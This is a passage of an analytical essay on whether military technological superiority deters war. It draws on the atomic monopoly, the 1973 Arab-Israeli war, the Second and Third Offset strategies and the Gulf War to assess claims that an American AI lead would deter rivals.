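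Truman was less sure about using the bomb than Moscow supposed. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes a meeting on July 21, 1948, a month into the blockade, at which military leaders asked for custody of the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission then held. Truman told them that "this isn't a military weapon", since it killed women, children and other unarmed people, and he soon turned them down. In September he gave tacit approval to NSC 30, a policy paper that left the decision to use atomic bombs to the president. The policy did not rule out their use, on the grounds that the slightest Soviet doubt about American willingness to use them might provoke the aggression the United States wanted to prevent. Truman assured military leaders that month that he would use the bomb if he had to, though he prayed he never would.

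### Why historians disagree

The monopoly did not prevent the blockade. It may have kept the blockade from becoming a war, at a time when the Soviet army was strong enough to take much of Western Europe. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* supports this view, but says there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin. Its case rests on their general fear of the bomb and on behavior consistent with that fear.

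Stalin was cautious elsewhere too. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan in 1945, withdrew troops from Iran in 1946, and let his demands on Turkey lapse. The bomb could account for this, but so could American industrial strength and the memory of the German invasion. Stalin would have behaved in much the same way whether the bomb deterred him or he simply didn't want another war.

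Scholars also look at different kinds of behavior. Some argue that the monopoly encouraged Stalin to take risks, and point to his stubbornness in negotiations. Others see little influence beyond his decision to build a bomb. Holloway thinks the monopoly made Moscow more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because compromise might look weak. At a conference in London in September 1945, weeks after Hiroshima, American officials hoped the Soviets would be more pliable but found them tougher. If Holloway is right, a military lead could deter attacks while making agreements harder to reach, including the agreements on pacing AI that Amodei now wants.

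### Preventive war

A temporary monopoly gives its owner a reason to fight before it ends. In a study of American planning for preventive war, Gentile writes that the idea of striking an enemy before it could launch a strategic air attack became widespread after 1945. American leaders were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with the ideal that Americans never strike first. The idea outlived the monopoly, and in August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech openly favoring a war for peace, which the government disowned.

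The military case for preventive war was also weak. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could have overrun continental Europe in about six months, according to an estimate Truman approved in 1948, or in as little as two, according to others. The British thought the West could muster only about ten divisions against it, while the Soviets had more than 30 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 at home. A preventive war would therefore probably have begun with the loss of the allies it was supposed to protect, and it would have required Truman, who disliked the bomb, to use it on a huge scale.

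The Soviet Union had a reason to strike first too, since the American stockpile was growing quickly. But it lacked a strategic air force and could not stop American bomb production. An attack on Western Europe would have started the atomic war it feared and left the American bomb factories untouched. Stalin was also fairly confident that the Americans would not attack suddenly, because they had too few bombs to win. He also had a reason to wait, because in August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, which he told his scientists would "remove the great danger from us".

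The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, 20 months later than the Soviet government's own target but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Stalin said afterward that if the bomb had come a year or a year and a half later, the Soviet Union might have had one "tested" on it. The remark may have been bravado or hindsight, but it suggests he took the danger of an American attack seriously.

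### Korea

The United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union after the Soviet test. In 1950 it had 299 by the official count, while the Soviet Union had perhaps five. That June, North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's support.

The Soviet bomb was probably not what changed Stalin's mind. As Holloway recounts, Moscow told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to attack in September 1949, almost four weeks after the test. Stalin agreed to help him only the following January. He explained to Kim that the Chinese communists, who had won their civil war, could now pay more attention to Korea. The American lead in bombs, which had hardly changed, did not stop Stalin.

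The American bomb did not keep China out of the Korean War either. Chinese leaders who opposed intervening feared that the United States would use the bomb to avoid defeat, while those in favor argued that the alliance with Moscow would deter its use. A handful of Soviet bombs thus helped offset hundreds of American ones. American officials studied atomic attacks several times and found few good targets. Chinese and North Korean troops were often dispersed or too close to friendly forces, and bombing China would have widened the war. Truman never seriously considered using the bomb in Korea. The bomb could threaten Soviet cities but added little to the defense of South Korea, so it met the effect condition for a war with the Soviet Union but not for a war like the one in Korea.

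President Eisenhower later claimed that a nuclear threat had produced the Korean armistice of July 1953. Holloway thinks Russian archives point to Stalin's death that March as the key event.

### Counting crises

Single cases are open to that kind of dispute, so political scientists have also compared many cases. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that appear to contradict each other.

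Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that the state with the larger arsenal can run a greater risk of nuclear war, and so is more likely to get its way in a crisis. He studies pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises with each other. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later book chapter presenting this research, uses 52 such pairs and counts a state as successful if it achieved its basic goals. It finds that the superior state was over ten times more likely to succeed than the inferior one.

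Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, all intended to compel rather than deter. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to nuclear weapons being poor tools for seizing territory and to the serious drawbacks of using them as punishment, but they allow that the weapons may still help to deter.

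Much of the contradiction comes from what each study counts. The Berlin blockade falls outside Kroenig's sample because only one side had the bomb. By his measure, it would be a success for the superior state, since the United States stayed in Berlin and got the West German state it wanted. Sechser and Fuhrmann would count it as a failed threat by a nonnuclear state, which is not evidence of whether American threats could force concessions. A larger arsenal could help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything new, which would reconcile the two results. The lab leaders' argument relies on this defensive benefit.

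However, when Higgins et al. reanalyzed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority*, his result disappeared under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. They point to a secure second-strike capability, rather than superiority, as the advantage in a crisis. The 2019 paper *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* argues that the result's sensitivity to such changes is to be expected because nuclear crises follow different logics, which a single average mixes together. Neither sample includes the crises that deterrence prevented.

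### How AI differs from the bomb

Hiroshima showed every government what an atomic bomb does, and a rival could then estimate the danger from the number of bombs and bombers. American officers knew how many bombs they had, but they still had to set up a committee to find out whether those bombs would win a war. Governments can't estimate the danger from AI in a similar way, because they can't convert an 18-month American lead in models into cities destroyed or invasion ships sunk.

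The bomb was also harder to copy than AI is. The Soviet Union had spies in the wartime Allied program and put huge resources into its own, but it still needed four years to build a bomb and did not have enough plutonium for a second until November 1949. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs trail American ones by only months. An AI lead is therefore likely to be much shorter, unless export controls make advanced chips as hard to obtain as plutonium was.

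AI may deter better than the bomb did in one respect. Truman treated the bomb as different from ordinary weapons, and it was of little use against troops in Korea. A commander could use AI to find targets or stop drones in a small war without crossing any comparable threshold, so a rival would have less reason to doubt that the defender would use it.

The monopoly years offer less reassurance about restraint than they first seem to. Neither side started a war, but the Americans could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew he had time to catch up. Amodei's comparison to a war between humans and mice describes a far greater advantage, and a government that expected its rival to gain that advantage would have much less reason to wait.

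## Precision weapons from the 1973 war to the Gulf War

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, although Israel had beaten both within six days in 1967 and still had the stronger forces. The war is probably the best-known case of military superiority failing to deter a weaker state. It also helped persuade American officers that they needed better conventional weapons to hold off the Soviet Union, and the United States used many of the resulting weapons against Iraq in 1991. These two decades are relevant to the first five conditions but provide little evidence about need, because the government bought the weapons from defense contractors that already worked for the armed forces.

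### Egypt's way around Israeli superiority

Egypt had ten times Israel's population, but both countries had economies of roughly $7 billion. Israel had better aircraft, more firepower and better-trained soldiers, and since 1967 it had held the Sinai Peninsula as a buffer. Egypt's leaders knew all this when they attacked, according to *The Egyptian offensive in the Sinai, 1973*, a chapter by the political scientist T. V. Paul (1994).

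Israeli leaders thought this knowledge would keep Egypt from attacking. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* describes the assumption, which Israelis later called "the konzeptzia" (the concept), that Egypt would not start a war it was certain to lose. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan expected no Arab attack before the early 1980s.

Egypt planned a war that it did not have to win outright. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, quotes the Egyptian chief of staff, General Shazly, who thought his army could neither destroy the Israeli forces in Sinai nor make them withdraw. He believed it could cross the Suez Canal, destroy the Bar-Lev line of fortifications on the far bank, and then defend what it had taken. Egyptian leaders expected about three weeks of fighting within 20 miles of the canal. They hoped this would be enough to make the United States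 and the Soviet Union intervene, and to make Washington press Israel into negotiations.

The Israeli air force was the greatest danger to this plan. Israel counted on its aircraft to destroy Arab ground forces. Brant's *Battlefield Air Interdiction in the 1973 Middle East War* describes the dense network of air defenses that the Arab states built to stop them. Soviet-made missiles on the west bank of the canal could reach aircraft some distance beyond the east bank. Under that cover, Egyptian infantry could dig in and use portable guided missiles against Israeli tanks. Egypt therefore did not need an air force equal to Israel's, as long as its troops stayed close to the canal.

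The political scientist Janice Gross Stein reconstructed Egypt's reasoning in a 1985 essay, *The View from Cairo*. In her account, President Anwar Sadat's government found the existing situation intolerable for both domestic and foreign reasons. It had not convinced itself that Egypt was the stronger side, and it looked for a kind of war in which Israel's strengths would matter less. Deterrence theorists call this "designing around" a deterrent.

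The rule p·B − C > S can describe such a choice if the attacker compares several plans. Suppose that reconquering all of Sinai would be worth 100 to Egypt, but has a 0.1 chance of success and costs 30. The plan's net value is 10 − 30 = −20. Crossing the canal and holding a strip of land would be worth 60, but has a 0.6 chance of success and costs 25, for a net value of 36 − 25 = 11. If peace is worth 0, Israeli superiority deters the first plan but not the second. An offer of negotiations that made peace worth 15 would deter both.

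Israel made no such offer. Quandt (2023) writes that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to consider a political alternative because she was convinced Israel would win easily if deterrence failed. Superiority may thus have weakened deterrence by giving the stronger side less reason to bargain.

Israel also had nuclear weapons, perhaps 20 to 25 according to one account that Paul cites. Egyptian leaders concluded that Israel would not use them in a war over Sinai, which was occupied territory, unless its own heartland was in grave danger. Paul infers from Sadat's earlier contacts with the American diplomat Henry Kissinger that Sadat wanted Israel to learn, through Washington, that his aims were limited. Sadat, though the attacker, thus seems to have promised the kind of restraint that Schelling wanted defenders to promise.

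Egypt's crossing of the canal succeeded, but on October 14, with Syria in trouble, Egypt sent tanks beyond its missile cover and lost about 250 of them in a day. Israel then crossed the canal in the other direction and cut off an Egyptian army. Even so, Sadat got the American mediation he had wanted, and *The 1973 Arab-Israeli war*, George Gawrych's study for the U.S. Army, concludes that Sadat achieved political success through a limited war.

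*McNair Paper Number 45* (1995), an American military study of deterrence in the Arab-Israeli wars, asks whether deterrence has succeeded or failed when an attacker plans around the defender's strengths. The answer is unclear for the 1973 war. Israeli strength kept Egypt from attempting a larger war, but Egypt still started one, and an Israeli on October 6 would reasonably have called that a failure.

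Egypt believed in Israel's superiority, so the belief condition held in that sense. Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’* finds that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well, and that misjudging what his army could do mattered more.

### Other weak attackers

One war could be an exception. In *Asymmetric Conflicts*, Paul (1994) studied six wars that weaker states began between 1904 and 1982, starting with Japan's attack on Russia. He tested four explanations: the attacker's strategic calculations, a short-term gain in its offensive capability, support from a great power, and the domestic structure of power. He rated each explanation from 0 to 10 for these wars and for occasions when leaders considered war but decided against it. In his conclusion, he singles out strategic calculation based on limited aims and a fait accompli as a major factor.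 The six wars can show how weaker states come to attack but can't be used to estimate how often superiority stops them.

The last of the six is Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. Argentina's rulers meant to "occupy to negotiate". They thought 5,000 men in defensive positions could hold out against a British force three times as large, but did not expect to have to. Argentine diplomats in London and New York had predicted Britain would impose sanctions but not fight. Britain had cut its naval presence in the area and issued no strong warning until March 31, two days before the landing.

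British forces retook the islands in June, so Britain was militarily superior, but its superiority had not deterred the invasion. Egypt and Argentina attacked for different reasons. Sadat expected Israel to fight and found a way to limit the damage, while the Argentine junta doubted that Britain would fight at all. Better British weapons would have done little to correct that doubt, as Alexander George's formula suggests, because a rival that sees almost no chance of retaliation hardly cares how much damage it would do.

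### Assault Breaker

The American armed forces studied the 1973 war closely because both sides had fought with modern American and Soviet equipment. Doyle writes in *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF* that the Air Force treated the conflict as a small version of a future war against the Soviet Union.

Such a war would have been far harder for NATO because the Warsaw Pact had more tanks and planned to attack in waves, or echelons. The first would wear down the defense, and later ones would break through. According to Adamsky, a scholar of military innovation, NATO and the U.S. Army recognized in the mid-1970s that their defenses could not withstand such an attack, and turned to microprocessors, lasers and precision-guided munitions. They wanted to hit the later waves far behind the front, before they could join the battle.

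This became the center of an offset strategy, an American plan to counter a rival's advantage in numbers or geography with superior technology and ways of fighting. People now call it the Second Offset. The first was President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, while the second aimed at denial.

In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a program called Assault Breaker to show that the idea could work. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* says it was designed to "rip the heart" out of a Soviet conventional attack. An aircraft flying behind NATO's lines would use radar to detect moving vehicles deep in enemy territory. A ground station would pick out the columns worth attacking and send their positions to a missile battery. Tanks can move a long way while a missile is in the air, so the radar would keep tracking them and a data link would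 correct the missile's course. The missile would release submunitions above the column, small weapons that would each search for a tank and strike it from above, where its armor is thinnest.

Most of these parts already existed in some form, and the hard part was making them work together quickly enough. In a test in New Mexico in late 1982, guided submunitions from a single missile hit all five tanks in a target group. But the tanks were parked and nobody was jamming the radar or the data link, so the test did not show that the weapon could stop an army in a German winter.

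The armed forces took much longer to acquire the weapons than DARPA took to demonstrate them. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the four-year program with laying the foundation for the JSTARS radar aircraft and the Army's ATACMS missile, among other systems. Both first saw combat in 1991, when JSTARS was still in development. According to DARPA, the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, which grew out of one of the submunitions, entered the Air Force's inventory in 1994. That was 16 years after the program began and three years after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The United States had a technical lead throughout, but it never fully met the absorption condition for the program's purpose of stopping Soviet tanks in Germany.

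### Ogarkov and the Soviet response

Soviet officers took the program seriously long before the weapons were ready. In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that long-range guided weapons, unmanned aircraft and new electronic control systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive. He thought their effectiveness was approaching that of weapons of mass destruction. His staff already used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a system that joined sensors to weapons in this way.

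This is unusually good evidence for the belief condition, because a rival's most senior officer publicly described the American technology as a fundamental change in war while most of it was still in development. The officer, who lost his post that September, did have a reason to exaggerate its importance, since he wanted the Soviet Union to invest in the same technology.

Ogarkov could also believe in the technology without being deterred by it. A news analysis from the time, *Ogarkov Tells How Soviets Can Win War in Europe*, presented him as the planner of a massive lightning strike that would defeat NATO without nuclear weapons. On that reading, precision weapons interested Ogarkov partly because they could help the Soviet Union attack. Missiles that can destroy tanks far behind the front can also destroy a defender's airfields and headquarters, so the technology could lower or raise an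 attacker's chance of a quick victory, depending on who had more of it.

Ogarkov had some reason to expect the Soviet Union would catch up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* quotes him listing American firsts that his country had matched, including the hydrogen bomb after one year and nuclear-powered missile submarines after seven. The magazine regarded such modesty as propaganda. The list also concerns individual weapons, whereas a reconnaissance-strike complex needed many good computers, which Soviet industry struggled to make.

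It is much harder to establish whether all this helped to keep the peace. NATO and the Soviet Union had already gone 29 years without a war when Assault Breaker began, so one would have expected peace to continue in the 1980s without it. Nuclear weapons are one obvious explanation. Even a war that began with only conventional weapons might have become nuclear if the Soviet Union had won in Germany, and guided missiles could not have added much to that fear. *Deterrence and Cold War* also stresses memories of the Second World War and the knowledge that another war, even a conventional one, would be far more destructive.

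Alliances mattered too. A quick Soviet victory would have been easier against a divided NATO, but in 1983 NATO members began deploying new American missiles despite huge protests. Soviet supply lines ran through Poland, whose government had declared martial law in December 1981 to suppress an opposition movement. The Soviet economy was also slowing, and by the end of the decade Mikhail Gorbachev was cutting the army to save money. Competition in military technology probably made this economic problem worse, but wearing a rival out in this way is closer to what Amodei calls outcompeting it than to deterrence.

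NATO may even have had enough forces already. In 1982, before any of the new weapons were in service, Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet Union would find it very difficult to overrun NATO's defenses quickly. If he was right, Assault Breaker could have made NATO stronger without deterring any attack that Moscow would otherwise have made. *Mearsheimer's folly* argues that his analysis is flawed, using the British corps in Germany as its main example. Military Strategy Magazine, which published the critique, faults most such assessments for neglecting NATO's actual doctrine, force structures and plans. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that NATO was weak.

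If Soviet leaders thought the new weapons would end their advantage in tanks, they had a reason to attack before the weapons arrived, but they did not. Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, argues that changes in relative strength tend to cause war only when leaders feel they must act now or never, and that this feeling strongly influences them for about three years at most. The American weapons arrived gradually over more than a decade, so no single year looked like the last chance to attack.

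### Kuwait and Desert Storm

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and occupied it within about two days. Iraq was technologically far behind the United States, but it was much stronger than Kuwait, and no American troops were in the way. Eight days earlier, according to the Iraqi transcript, Saddam Hussein had told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. He may have doubted that the Americans would come, or thought that casualties would make them give up, and he could have believed either even if he knew his weapons were inferior.

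The United States had not clearly threatened to defend Kuwait, so the invasion is weaker evidence against technological deterrence than it looks. The following months were a better test, although of compellence rather than deterrence, because the aim was now to make Iraq withdraw. The United States and its partners sent more than half a million troops and set a deadline of January 15, 1991, but Saddam did not withdraw.

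Time pressure then affected the stronger side. General Colin Powell, the senior American officer, had argued for containing Iraq with sanctions and military pressure, which he thought might take a year or two to wear Saddam down. President George H. W. Bush reportedly answered, "I don't think there is time politically for that strategy." Paul explains that Bush feared losing allied and domestic support. A government with a large military lead may therefore also feel it must use it while it can, even when its rival is not about to catch up.

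The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and then defeated its army in Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting. DARPA lists the F-117 stealth fighter and JSTARS among the revolutionary systems of the war. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions American aircraft dropped but did much of the damage to bridges, command posts and aircraft shelters. Iraq fought in open desert without an ally, so the war could not show how the same weapons would have performed against the Soviet army in Germany.

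Chinese officers still found it convincing. The National Interest's *What Scares China's Military* (2014) explains that the Iraqi army had more combat experience and somewhat better technology than their own, so they could imagine how China would have fared. Liu's *China-US rivalry* calls the war a rude awakening for them. On January 13, 1993, nearly two years after the coalition's victory, China's Central Military Commission held a special meeting on strategy, according to Lai's *China’s Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*. The new strategy that year prepared China for local wars under high-technology conditions.

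The political scientist Fravel counts nine Chinese national military strategies since 1949 and considers only three, from 1956, 1980 and 1993, major changes. He argues that shifts in how others fight give China a reason to change its strategy, but that its army can do so only when the Communist Party's leaders are united. They were divided after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, which may explain the two-year delay between the Gulf War and the 1993 strategy. The army then gave more weight to airpower and looked into long-range precision strike, as The National Interest's *The 1 Picture (And War) That Haunts China's Military Like No Other* describes.

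The Gulf War thus met the belief condition for China more completely than any test or speech could have. Chinese planners also learned from it what to build, and by 2014 the Pentagon was worried about losing its advantage in precision weapons. The United States kept a large lead for about two decades after showing what it could do, because China needed that long to develop the missiles, satellites and trained crews.

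### Strategy and the balance of forces

In acTVism's *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), Mearsheimer says that a state planning a major conventional attack can choose among three strategies. In a blitzkrieg, armored forces break through and drive deep to win quickly. In an attrition strategy, the attacker wears the defender down in a long series of battles. In a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes some territory by surprise and then defends it. In his 1983 book, he argues that deterrence depends less on the numerical balance of forces than on which strategy the attacker expects to be able to use and how it expects that strategy to turn out.

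Germany's attack on France best supports his view. Mearsheimer recounts that after the fall of Poland in September 1939, German generals held Hitler back from attacking France because they were not confident of success. By May 1940, when they attacked, the balance of forces had changed much less than their plan, which was now to send tanks through the Ardennes forest and cut off the Allied armies to the north.

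Egypt's attack in 1973 also fits Mearsheimer's theory. Israel measured the military balance correctly but was still surprised, because it assumed Egypt would go to war only to win outright. But Mearsheimer thinks limited aims are seldom attractive, since limited wars tend to escalate, and he explains Egypt's choice by the strength of its political motives. This makes his theory harder to test, because military prospects can explain why a state holds back and political motives can explain why it attacks despite poor prospects.

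Strategy and technology are also compatible explanations, because technology affects which strategies an army can use. Egypt could adopt its strategy only because Soviet missiles kept Israeli aircraft away from the canal, and Assault Breaker was meant to deny the Soviet army the option of a blitzkrieg. Numbers matter too when they are very uneven. Mearsheimer accepts that a dissatisfied state with a huge advantage is especially hard to deter, and cites Germany's invasion of Poland.

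His claim is best read as correcting the habit of comparing whole armies. A weapon helps deterrence when it spoils the particular plan a rival would otherwise use, and a defender with much better weapons overall can still leave the rival one good plan. For AI, the effect condition therefore has to be checked against each plan. A system that would stop a full invasion might do little against a blockade or the sudden seizure of a small island, and a rival that believed the system would stop an invasion would have good reason to choose one of those instead.

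## The Third Offset, 2014 to 2018

By 2014, China and Russia could fire guided weapons nearly as far and as accurately as the United States. The Pentagon responded with the Third Offset, the first offset strategy to rely mainly on AI. The episode is most useful for judging duration, absorption and need. It is less useful for judging effect and belief, because the officials behind it left office before they had many new weapons to show a rival.

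### The loss of the precision-weapons advantage

Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer, became deputy secretary of defense in May 2014. By then, American forces had spent more than a decade fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan while China and Russia built long-range missiles and air defenses, as Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) recount in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's history office. Work wanted the Pentagon to treat both countries as competitors, while the White House still hoped for a partnership with China. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort, known as the Third Offset, on November 15, 2014.

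Work described three difficulties to Eliason in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017). Most American forces were in the United States, so a rival that attacked a neighbor would begin with more troops there. China and Russia had also nearly matched American "battle networks", which connect sensors, commanders, weapons and supplies across a region. And they had spent heavily on cyberattack, jamming and antisatellite weapons that could disable American networks.

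Greg Grant, Work's former special assistant, calls a war over Taiwan "an away game" in Manea's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025). China could use all the forces on its mainland, while the United States would have to cross the Pacific and operate from a few airfields and ports. Chinese missiles can reach those airfields and American aircraft carriers, so the United States might never win the control of the air that its way of fighting depends on.

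Grant concludes that equal weapons are dangerous for the side with fewer of them. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. If 100 American aircraft met 200 equally good Chinese ones, the American force would have a quarter of the strength, and its aircraft would have to be four times as effective to make the fight even. Real battles don't fit the model exactly, but it explains why Work wanted superiority and not just parity.

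### Five uses of AI

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had told the Pentagon that it could outdo rival battle networks by adding AI and autonomous machines to its own. In an October 2016 talk reported by the trade publication C4ISRNET, Robert Work divided this idea into five parts.

1. Learning systems: software finds patterns in more data than people can read. Work's example was Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Software had searched social media and put together pictures of one Russian missile launcher, first near the site and later heading into Russia with a missile missing.
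2. Human–machine collaboration: software combines information so that a person can decide faster. Work described an operator who watches machines exchange data and steps in when a decision is needed, which could matter in a missile attack.
3. Assisted human operations: soldiers carry equipment that helps them directly, such as wearable electronics or a powered exoskeleton. Work excluded changes to the body itself, which he believed rivals were pursuing.
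4. Human–machine combat teaming: crewed and uncrewed machines fight together. The Army was already pairing Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones.
5. Networked autonomous weapons: weapons share information and act partly on their own. In the Perdix demonstration, which Hasik (2018) describes in *Beyond the Third Offset*, a hundred tiny aircraft cooperated on reconnaissance, and later versions might carry out attacks.

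These technologies would affect a rival's decision in different ways. A swarm that found and struck landing ships would lower the attacker's chance of winning. Software like that in the Flight 17 example identifies the culprit afterward, which makes punishment easier to justify but does not stop the attack. An exoskeleton might save soldiers' lives without changing any government's view of how a war would end.

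### Deterrence, organization and doctrine

Work consistently presented the Third Offset as a way to prevent war. He ran it through an Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, and told Eliason that he chose the word "capabilities" over "technology" because new equipment was only part of the plan. According to Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation*, he said in December 2016 that the strategy "helps deter a conventional conflict with a large state power". He reasoned that a rival would not start a war that American forces were sure to win. This is deterrence by denial, though it doesn't account for cases like 1973, when Egypt attacked Israel despite Israel's military superiority.

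His colleague Arati Prabhakar, then the director of DARPA, gave a more specific account of how a new capability might deter. At the October 2016 event, she described an experimental spaceplane and argued that if the United States could replace a satellite the next day, an enemy would have less reason to shoot one down. The enemy could watch the launches and work out what an attack would achieve. It would be harder for an enemy to observe software that helps a commander decide faster, or to work out how that software would affect an attack.

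Work also insisted that technology would not be enough. He compared his own time to the years between the world wars, when any major power could obtain tanks, radios and aircraft. Germany combined them into the blitzkrieg, and the United States and Japan took the lead in aircraft carriers. He therefore asked the Army and Air Force for a successor to AirLand Battle, their 1980s doctrine for fighting the Soviet Union, and paid for war games in which officers could try new ideas. By January 2017 a shared archive held the results of more than 250 games.

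Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, doubts that much changed. He finds that leaders tended to equate innovation with information technology and did little of the necessary work on organization and doctrine. The armed services also resisted. Grant recalls that the Navy wanted more ships and the Air Force more fighters, even though Chinese missiles were making both easier to destroy. A Navy official told Gentile and colleagues that his service accepted the need for new technology but had a fleet to maintain and could not pay for a redesign without giving up some of its missions.

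### The budget

Estimates of what the Third Offset cost vary because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) reports that Ashton Carter, Hagel's successor, proposed $72 billion for research and development in fiscal year 2017. That was 2.8 percent more than the year before, or less than 1 percent more after inflation. The figure covered all defense research and development, most of which had no special connection to the Third Offset.

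Work gave a narrower figure in December 2015, before the 2017 budget came out. According to the news site Breaking Defense, he told a conference to expect $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations, and said more money would follow in later years for whatever worked. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, had a much smaller budget, which grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

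These are all annual sums, not multi-year totals for the Third Offset, and adding them together would count some of the money twice.

### A lead of perhaps five years

Work did not expect the new advantage to last. When the Pentagon began developing precision weapons and stealth in the 1970s, he said in the same speech, "we knew the Russians, the Soviets, couldn't follow". He could not assume that about AI, because commercial companies were developing it and software crosses borders easily, legally or not. The following October he said that "we may only have an advantage of five years", USNI News reported. He compared AI to the rifle and the railroad, which many countries adopted quickly in the nineteenth century.

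A Pentagon official illustrated the change to Gentile and colleagues with the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. The United States had banned its export to the Soviet Union because Soviet engineers might have learned something from its electronics. By the mid-2010s, he said, such a ban would have been pointless because Chinese companies would have been supplying the parts.

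A five-year lead is short by the standards of military procurement. One of the weapons that came out of Assault Breaker reached the Air Force 16 years after the program began. If American forces took that long to field a new AI capability, then by the fielding equation the United States would have a fielded lead only if China took more than 11 years to field its own.

Work said he did not mind "fast followers" as long as the United States was a "fast leader". Deterrence would then rest on a series of short leads, and the armed forces would have to use each one before rivals caught up. This would demand much more of them than the Second Offset did, when a single set of weapons gave the United States an advantage for decades.

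Hasik also suggests that China might gain more from the technology than the United States. American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, aircraft carriers and large stocks of supplies, all of which are good targets for cheap, accurate autonomous weapons. Once such weapons are widely available, China could use them to offset American military advantages. He also cites the military scholar Benjamin Jensen's worry that machines able to speed up decisions in battle could make a preemptive attack more likely to succeed. If so, the restraint condition would be harder to meet for both sides.

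Hasik suggests that the United States could threaten a distant blockade of China's sea trade, beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. This would need no technical breakthrough. It would deter mainly by punishment, and would take advantage of geography instead of trying to overcome it.

### What survived after 2017

The Third Offset depended heavily on Work himself. James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, accepted many of its ideas but dropped the name. Work left that July. His successor, the former Boeing executive Patrick Shanahan, led the deterrence panel only once, and the panel last met in the summer of 2018.

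Gentile and colleagues conclude that the short-lived Third Offset did not produce a set of capabilities that offset those of China and Russia, but that it did change how the Pentagon thought. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states, not terrorism, as the main concern and gave AI and autonomy a prominent place. The evidence that the Third Offset changed the Pentagon's thinking is weaker than the evidence on capabilities, because it comes largely from interviews with people who had worked on the Third Offset. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show a direct link to the 2018 strategy, and that the shift might have happened anyway.

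Several programs outlasted the name:

- The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which Carter set up in Silicon Valley to buy commercial technology quickly, became permanent in 2018 and lost the word "Experimental".
- The Strategic Capabilities Office also became permanent. One of its early successes was to turn the SM-6, an air-defense missile, into a weapon against ships.
- Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, went on to become one of the Pentagon's best-known AI programs.
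- The Air Force is building drones to fly alongside its fighters, an idea that Grant traces to DARPA experiments from this period.
- The Army took up land-based antiship missiles. Grant says the discussion began after he and a colleague slipped a line about the Army's old coastal artillery into a speech for Hagel.

Some of these, most obviously the antiship missiles, could help defend Taiwan. But AI contributed little to the SM-6 and the Army's missiles. The parts of the Third Offset that produced a weapon against an invasion fleet fastest were mostly new uses for old equipment.

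### Deterrence since 2014

The United States has not fought a war with China or Russia in the 12 years since Hagel's speech. If the risk of war with a useless deterrent is 5 percent a year, as assumed earlier, a perfect deterrent would make this outcome less than twice as likely. Even that comparison overstates the evidence for the Third Offset, which had fielded little for most of the period.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is not good evidence against it either. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and had said beforehand that it would not send troops to fight there, so Russia did not have to expect to fight American forces, however good their networks were.

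The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of how this technology affects fighting. Grant, who has spent two years working with Ukrainian frontline units, describes software that guides a drone to its target once the pilot has tapped it on a screen, so the drone can hit the target even if its signal is jammed nearby. He says drones have made it almost impossible for either army to gather a large force near the front unseen. This would make it harder to win quickly on land, and Mearsheimer thinks the prospect of a quick victory matters most for deterrence. But Russia could not have taken this into account in 2022, because the two armies learned most of it during the war. Both armies now have the technology, so the war is also poor evidence that one side can keep such an advantage to itself.

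There is little evidence of what adversaries believed. In his December 2015 speech, Work quoted the Russian chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, as saying that Russia was preparing to fight on a "roboticized battlefield". Gerasimov evidently took the technology seriously, as Ogarkov had in 1984. But he meant robots that Russia would build, and nothing in the remark suggests he expected America's to be better.

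### Commercial AI then and frontier labs now

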